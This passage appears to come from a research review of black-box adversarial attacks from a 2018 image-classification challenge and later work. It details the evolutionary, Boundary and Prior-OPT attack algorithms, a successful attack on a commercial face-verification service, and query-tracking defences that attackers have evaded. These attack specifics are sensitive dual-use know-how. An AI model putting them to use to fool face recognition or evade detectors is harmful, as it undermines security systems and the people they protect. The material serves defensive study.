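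The attack draws noise for a grid of 10×10 pixels with three colours, enlarges it smoothly to 40×40 and places it in the middle of the 64×64 image. The search therefore has 300 dimensions instead of 12,288. Cheng and Dong assumed, citing Guo and colleagues, that smooth noise gives better directions. They also assumed that changes to the main object are the most useful. The noise never changes the border, which makes up about 61% of the image. Any alteration already in the border normally only fades as the image moves towards the original.

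Each step combines the sideways and inward moves. If *x* is the photograph, *x̃* the current adversarial image and *z̃* the enlarged noise, the attack computes

*x*_line = *x̃* + μ(*x* − *x̃*)

*x*_new = *x*_line + σ · ‖*x̃* − *x*‖₂ · *z̃* / ‖*z̃*‖₂

The attack then rescales *x*_new to be exactly as far from the photograph as *x*_line. If the current distance is 5, μ is 0.01 and σ is 0.03, the inward move reduces the distance to 4.95, and the attack then adds noise of length 0.15. If the noise is at right angles to the line towards the photograph, the distance rises to about 4.952, and rescaling brings it back to 4.95. The attack checks the result with one query and, if the label is still wrong, keeps the new image, which is 1% closer than before. The original Boundary Attack checks the sideways and inward moves separately, so a successful step takes two queries.

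The attack adjusts μ according to the share *P* of recent steps that succeeded:

μ ← μ · exp(*P* − 1/5)

At a success rate of 40%, μ grows by 22% and the attack moves inwards faster. μ shrinks by 18% if every step fails and stays constant if one in five succeeds. At that success rate, with μ fixed at 0.01, 1,000 queries would give 200 successful steps and reduce the distance by 87%. In practice μ falls as the image approaches the closest point on the boundary, so progress slows.

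The attack also learns which of the 300 values are worth changing. It stores a variance *c*ᵢᵢ for each of them, on the diagonal of a covariance matrix, and draws larger changes where the variance is larger. After every successful step with noise *z*, it updates a running record *p* of successful directions, and then the variances:

*p* ← (1 − *c*_c) · *p* + √(*c*_c(2 − *c*_c)) · *z*/σ

*c*ᵢᵢ ← (1 − *c*_cov) · *c*ᵢᵢ + *c*_cov · *p*ᵢ²

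Cheng and Dong set *c*_c to 0.01 and *c*_cov to 0.001. With this *c*_c, the record keeps 99% of its old value and adds about 14% of the new step. If successful steps keep brightening the same patch, their contributions add up, so *p*ᵢ² grows and the attack makes larger changes there. If they brighten and darken it equally often, the contributions mostly cancel.

### Tests on faces and ImageNet

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) developed the attack further in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. Their version starts from random pixels or a photograph of the target person, without using a substitute model. At each step it changes only a twentieth of the values, favouring those with a large variance.

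They also proved why a walk like this needs a deliberate step towards the original image. In *n* dimensions, random noise is almost always at right angles to that direction, so it nearly always increases the distance. With noise centred on zero, the chance of getting closer falls at least as fast as 1/*n*².

On 500 pairs of photographs of the same person, Dong and colleagues tried to stop a face-recognition model, SphereFace, from matching them. After 1,000 queries, the typical change per pixel value was about 10 brightness steps out of 255, compared with 39 for the Boundary Attack. (These figures and those below are square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper, converted to the 255-step scale.)

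They then tested the parts of the attack, this time with 10,000 queries. Without any of the improvements, the typical change was 4.1 steps. Adapting the variances reduced it only to 4.0, and changing a few values at a time reduced it to 3.3. The full attack, which also searched a smaller space, reached 1.5. Reducing the search to 300 dimensions therefore probably mattered more in the challenge than adapting the variances.

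The search space can also be too small. With a 15×15 grid, the attack on faces improved quickly at first but ended with relatively large changes, so Dong and colleagues chose 45×45. In the challenge, the attack stopped after 1,000 queries, so a fast start mattered more and a coarse grid made sense.

The attack also worked on a commercial face-verification service run by Tencent. Dong and colleagues took ten pairs of photos of different people and altered one in each pair until the service accepted both as the same person. With up to 10,000 queries, the typical change was 13 brightness steps, compared with 33 for the Boundary Attack.

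Their tests on 100 ImageNet photographs are closer to the challenge. The table shows the typical change per pixel value, in brightness steps, for attacks on an Inception v3 classifier.

| Queries | Untargeted: Boundary | Untargeted: evolutionary | Targeted: Boundary | Targeted: evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 | 19 | 49 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 2.6 | 26 | 8.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

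At 1,000 queries, the evolutionary attack reduced the typical change by more than 60% in the untargeted case but by less than 40% in the targeted one. It needed more queries to gain a large lead on targeted attacks, which may be why csy530216 came second in the untargeted track but outside the top four in the targeted one.

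## How effective were the winning attacks, and have the findings held up?

Brendel and colleagues compared the attacks by how large a change each needed to fool five models. Three were the winning defences, by Petuum-CMU, JeromeR and Wilson (a team from Tsinghua University). The baselines were the ordinary ResNet-18 and the ResNet-50 trained with adversarial logit pairing. They tested each model against the five baseline attacks, the five best entries from the untargeted track, and four white-box attacks.

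With only 1,000 queries per image, the winning attacks came much closer to the strength of white-box attacks than the baseline attacks did. The defences resisted both the baseline and the winning attacks far better than the baseline models did, but they kept only a small part of this advantage against white-box attacks.

The organizers plotted these results but did not quantify the remaining gap, and there are two reasons to think it was wider than it looked. First, a model's score in the competition was the median, over all images, of the smallest distance found by any of the top five attacks. If the organizers used the same measure here, as seems likely, each result combines five attacks with 1,000 queries each, while an attacker with 1,000 queries in total could run only one of them. Second, the white-box attacks may have been too weak, as gradient attacks with few steps had been in Mosbach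 and colleagues' tests of logit pairing.

The organizers also published some of the altered photographs. For three images, they show the smallest untargeted change that any winning attack found against each winning defence. The changes are clearly visible on a lighthouse and a bus, though they wouldn't mislead a person, and are hard to see on a parking meter. The targeted changes are much larger and contain features of the target class, such as dog faces or parts of a pizza.

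Brendel and colleagues concluded that nobody should consider a deployed system safe just because it hides the model's internals or limits the number of queries. The untargeted results support this, as do later attacks on commercial services by Brunner, Dong and their colleagues. The targeted results support it less well, at least where a person might look at the image and notice a visible dog face.

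### What the rankings can't show

The final standings compare whole programs, so they don't show which part of an attack made it work. JeromeR and Petuum-CMU published no scores with any component removed. Only ttbrunner measured its components separately under the challenge's rules.

Some teams probably also had an advantage against particular models. Petuum-CMU's winning defence combined a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152, all trained with TRADES. One of the two substitutes in its targeted attack was another ResNet-152 trained the same way. The defence was one of the five target models that determined the attack scores, so in a fifth of its cases Petuum-CMU was attacking a model closely related to its own substitutes. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of black-box attacks, found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in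 the same way. JeromeR was in a similar position, having trained both its third-placed defence and four of its substitutes on adversarial examples from DDN.

Nobody has tested how much this helped, but the scoring limits the possible benefit. Even if all 500 of an attack's distances against its own team's defence fell below the median, its score would be the 37.5th percentile of its distances on the other four models, instead of the 50th. For Petuum-CMU, the help would have come against the defence that other attackers struggled with most, since Zhang and colleagues report that it beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance.

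One of ttbrunner's two substitute models was the organizers' ResNet-18. Wilson's second-placed defence had been trained on adversarial examples made with that same model, among others, so the ResNet-18's gradients were probably less useful against this defence.

The results may not carry over to larger images either, because random search gets harder as the number of input values grows. A typical ImageNet input of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, about 12 times as many as a Tiny ImageNet image.

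### A newer attack with measured weights

In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), Ma, Xu and colleagues, including Shuyu Cheng of csy530216, present Prior-OPT, an attack that uses ideas from several of the challenge entries. Like JeromeR's attack, it looks for a direction θ from the photograph in which the target model's label changes after the shortest distance, *g*(θ). Prior-OPT starts with one direction and repeatedly adjusts it, whereas JeromeR tried 22 fixed directions.

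To decide which way to turn, the attack combines substitute gradients with random directions:

1. **Test the substitutes.** The attack turns θ slightly towards each substitute's gradient *p* and finds the new distance to the boundary by binary search.
2. **Test random directions.** It turns θ slightly towards each random direction and submits the image at the old distance. If the label is still wrong, the boundary has come closer or stayed where it was. This takes one query per direction.
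3. **Combine them.** The attack adds up the random directions, with a plus or minus sign according to each answer, to form a single direction *v*. It then measures the effect of *v* by binary search as well.

With *s* substitutes and a small step σ, the estimated gradient of the distance is

Σᵢ [(*g*(θ + σ*p*ᵢ) − *g*(θ)) / σ] · *p*ᵢ + [(*g*(θ + σ*v*) − *g*(θ)) / σ] · *v*

where the sum runs over the *s* substitutes. The attack moves θ against this gradient. ttbrunner had given its substitute gradient a fixed weight of 0.5, however good or bad it was. Prior-OPT measures the weight each time, so a useless gradient gets a weight near zero.

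Ma and colleagues also calculated how well such an estimate lines up with the true gradient. With one substitute and *q* directions in total, the expected squared cosine of the angle between them is

α² + (1 − α²) · (2(*q* − 2)/π + 1) / (*d* − 1)

where *d* is the number of pixel values and α is the cosine for the substitute's gradient alone. Take 200 directions and a poor substitute with an α of 0.1. For an image of the challenge's size, the typical cosine is about 0.10 with random directions only and 0.14 with the substitute. For a 224×224 image, it rises from 0.03 to 0.10. A substitute that is only moderately useful on small images can therefore make a large difference on bigger ones.

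### How the challenge's methods compare with it

Ma and colleagues tested Prior-OPT on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against 11 earlier attacks, including the evolutionary attack by Dong and colleagues and Brunner's biased Boundary Attack. They ran Brunner's attack with only the gradient bias, without the Perlin noise and the mask, so it probably performed worse than the full attack would have.

The table shows mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks on three undefended models. A "transferred start" means the attack began from an adversarial example made on a substitute model, as csy530216 did in 2018.

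| Attack | Inception-v4, 1,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | ViT, 1,000 queries | ViT, 10,000 queries | SENet-154, 1,000 queries | SENet-154, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary Attack | 38.8 | 14.2 | 22.7 | 8.6 | 24.4 | 9.0 |
| Biased Boundary Attack, transferred start | 26.3 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 6.5 | 13.1 | 6.1 |
| Prior-OPT | 49.3 | 4.0 | 26.6 | 3.8 | 29.6 | 3.4 |
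| Prior-OPT, transferred start | 22.9 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 3.2 |

At 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT was clearly better. At the challenge's limit of 1,000, the older attack was ahead on all three models when neither attack used a transferred start, and not far behind when both did. On a fourth model, GC ViT, the older attack led with a transferred start too, by 16.0 to 16.9. At 1,000 queries, the starting image mattered more than which of the two attacks was used.

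Targeted attacks remain much harder with so few queries. Ma and colleagues counted an attack on GC ViT as successful if the distance was below about 12.3, which corresponds to a typical change of 8 brightness steps out of 255. With two substitutes, targeted Prior-OPT succeeded on 2.6% of images after 1,000 queries and on 60.7% after 20,000. A version that used only the substitutes' gradients, without random directions, reached 9.7% after 1,000 queries but never exceeded 12.7%.

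This may help explain the targeted track, where Petuum-CMU relied on its substitute models and beat ttbrunner, which mixed gradients with random steps. With a small query budget, the random steps may not have time to help. The evidence is indirect, since GC ViT had no defence and Petuum-CMU used a different attack.

It also qualifies the organizers' conclusion about query limits. By the same standard, untargeted Prior-OPT with a transferred start succeeded on 63.2% of images against the same model after 1,000 queries. A limit of 1,000 queries thus gave little protection against untargeted attacks but stopped most targeted ones.

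The evolutionary attack has held up better on targeted attacks than on untargeted ones. In targeted attacks on ViT, it reached a mean distance of 8.3 (lower is better) after 20,000 queries without a substitute model, while Prior-OPT with two substitutes reached 12.7. A simpler variant of Prior-OPT, which spends one query on each substitute's gradient instead of a binary search, reached 7.5. In the untargeted case, the evolutionary attack reached 6.7 after 10,000 queries, while Prior-OPT with two substitutes reached 3.6.

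JeromeR's decision to use many different substitutes also looks sound. With 1,000 queries against a Swin Transformer, Prior-OPT's mean untargeted distance fell from 69.4 with one substitute to 37.7 with five, and most of the gain came from adding the second. Substitutes even helped against CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts instead of labelled photographs. With 10,000 queries, an attack without substitutes succeeded on 19.4% of images, while Prior-OPT with five ImageNet classifiers as substitutes succeeded on 89.8%.

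Other work also supports using substitute models. Zheng and colleagues tested 29 query-based attacks, and the best label-only method, CISA, used one. But attacks without substitutes still exist. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) divides current label-only attacks into those with and without substitutes, which is roughly how the challenge's entries differed.

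### Gradient methods and robust substitutes

Some of the gradient methods that the teams ran on their substitute models have held up much better than others. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of white-box attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model. It scored attacks by how close they came to the best result any of them found for each image, with 100% as a perfect score.

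DDN, which Rony's team had used in the challenge, ranked first for L2 distance on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it scored 92.9%, the same as a newer attack called APGD. The Fast Gradient Method, JeromeR's other choice, scored 37.9%, and Foolbox's version of DeepFool scored 40.6%. Petuum-CMU had used DeepFool from the same library. Rony co-wrote the study, but the benchmark's code is public, so others can check the ranking. However, the benchmark doesn't measure transfer, and an attack that finds the smallest change on a substitute doesn't necessarily find the change that works best on the target.

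Adversarially trained substitutes have had more mixed results against newer defences. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that a robust substitute raised success rates by up to 6.42%, but the best attack, BASES, still succeeded in only 12.5% of cases against the strongest defence, a Swin-L model. BASES normally uses the target model's scores, which the challenge hid. A robust substitute made attacks on undefended models less effective, which supports JeromeR's decision to keep some ordinary substitutes.

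### Defences that track queries

The challenge had prohibited defences that look for suspicious series of queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed one that stores each user's recent queries and calculates the average distance from each new image to its nearest neighbours among them. If the average is too small, the defence flags the query as a possible attack. The threshold is set so that ordinary training images, sent in random order, would be flagged 0.1% of the time.

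*Blacklight* (2020) made the comparison require less computation by reducing each image to a small set of hash values, a kind of fingerprint. It flags a query that shares too many of these values with an earlier query. Researchers have since evaded several of these detectors.

A surveillance camera also sends many nearly identical images, so similar queries don't always mean an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check. The system first picks out groups of similar queries, then examines how the model's scores change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each image based on the model's earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores that harmless frames shouldn't have.

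In tests that included the Boundary Attack, the system detected up to 100% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless sequences. Earlier detectors had caught 97% of attacks but wrongly flagged 42% of harmless sequences. Even a 6% rate could be too high for a busy service, because if one sequence in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 60 false alarms for every real attack.

None of these studies tested the challenge entries. ttbrunner and csy530216 walked along the boundary in small steps, much as the Boundary Attack does, so a detector of this kind would probably have caught them. JeromeR's search also sent many similar images. In Petuum-CMU's published pseudocode, the attack submits only three finished images per photograph, so a detector would have very few queries to compare. A service that tracks queries would still need a model that resists transferred adversarial examples.
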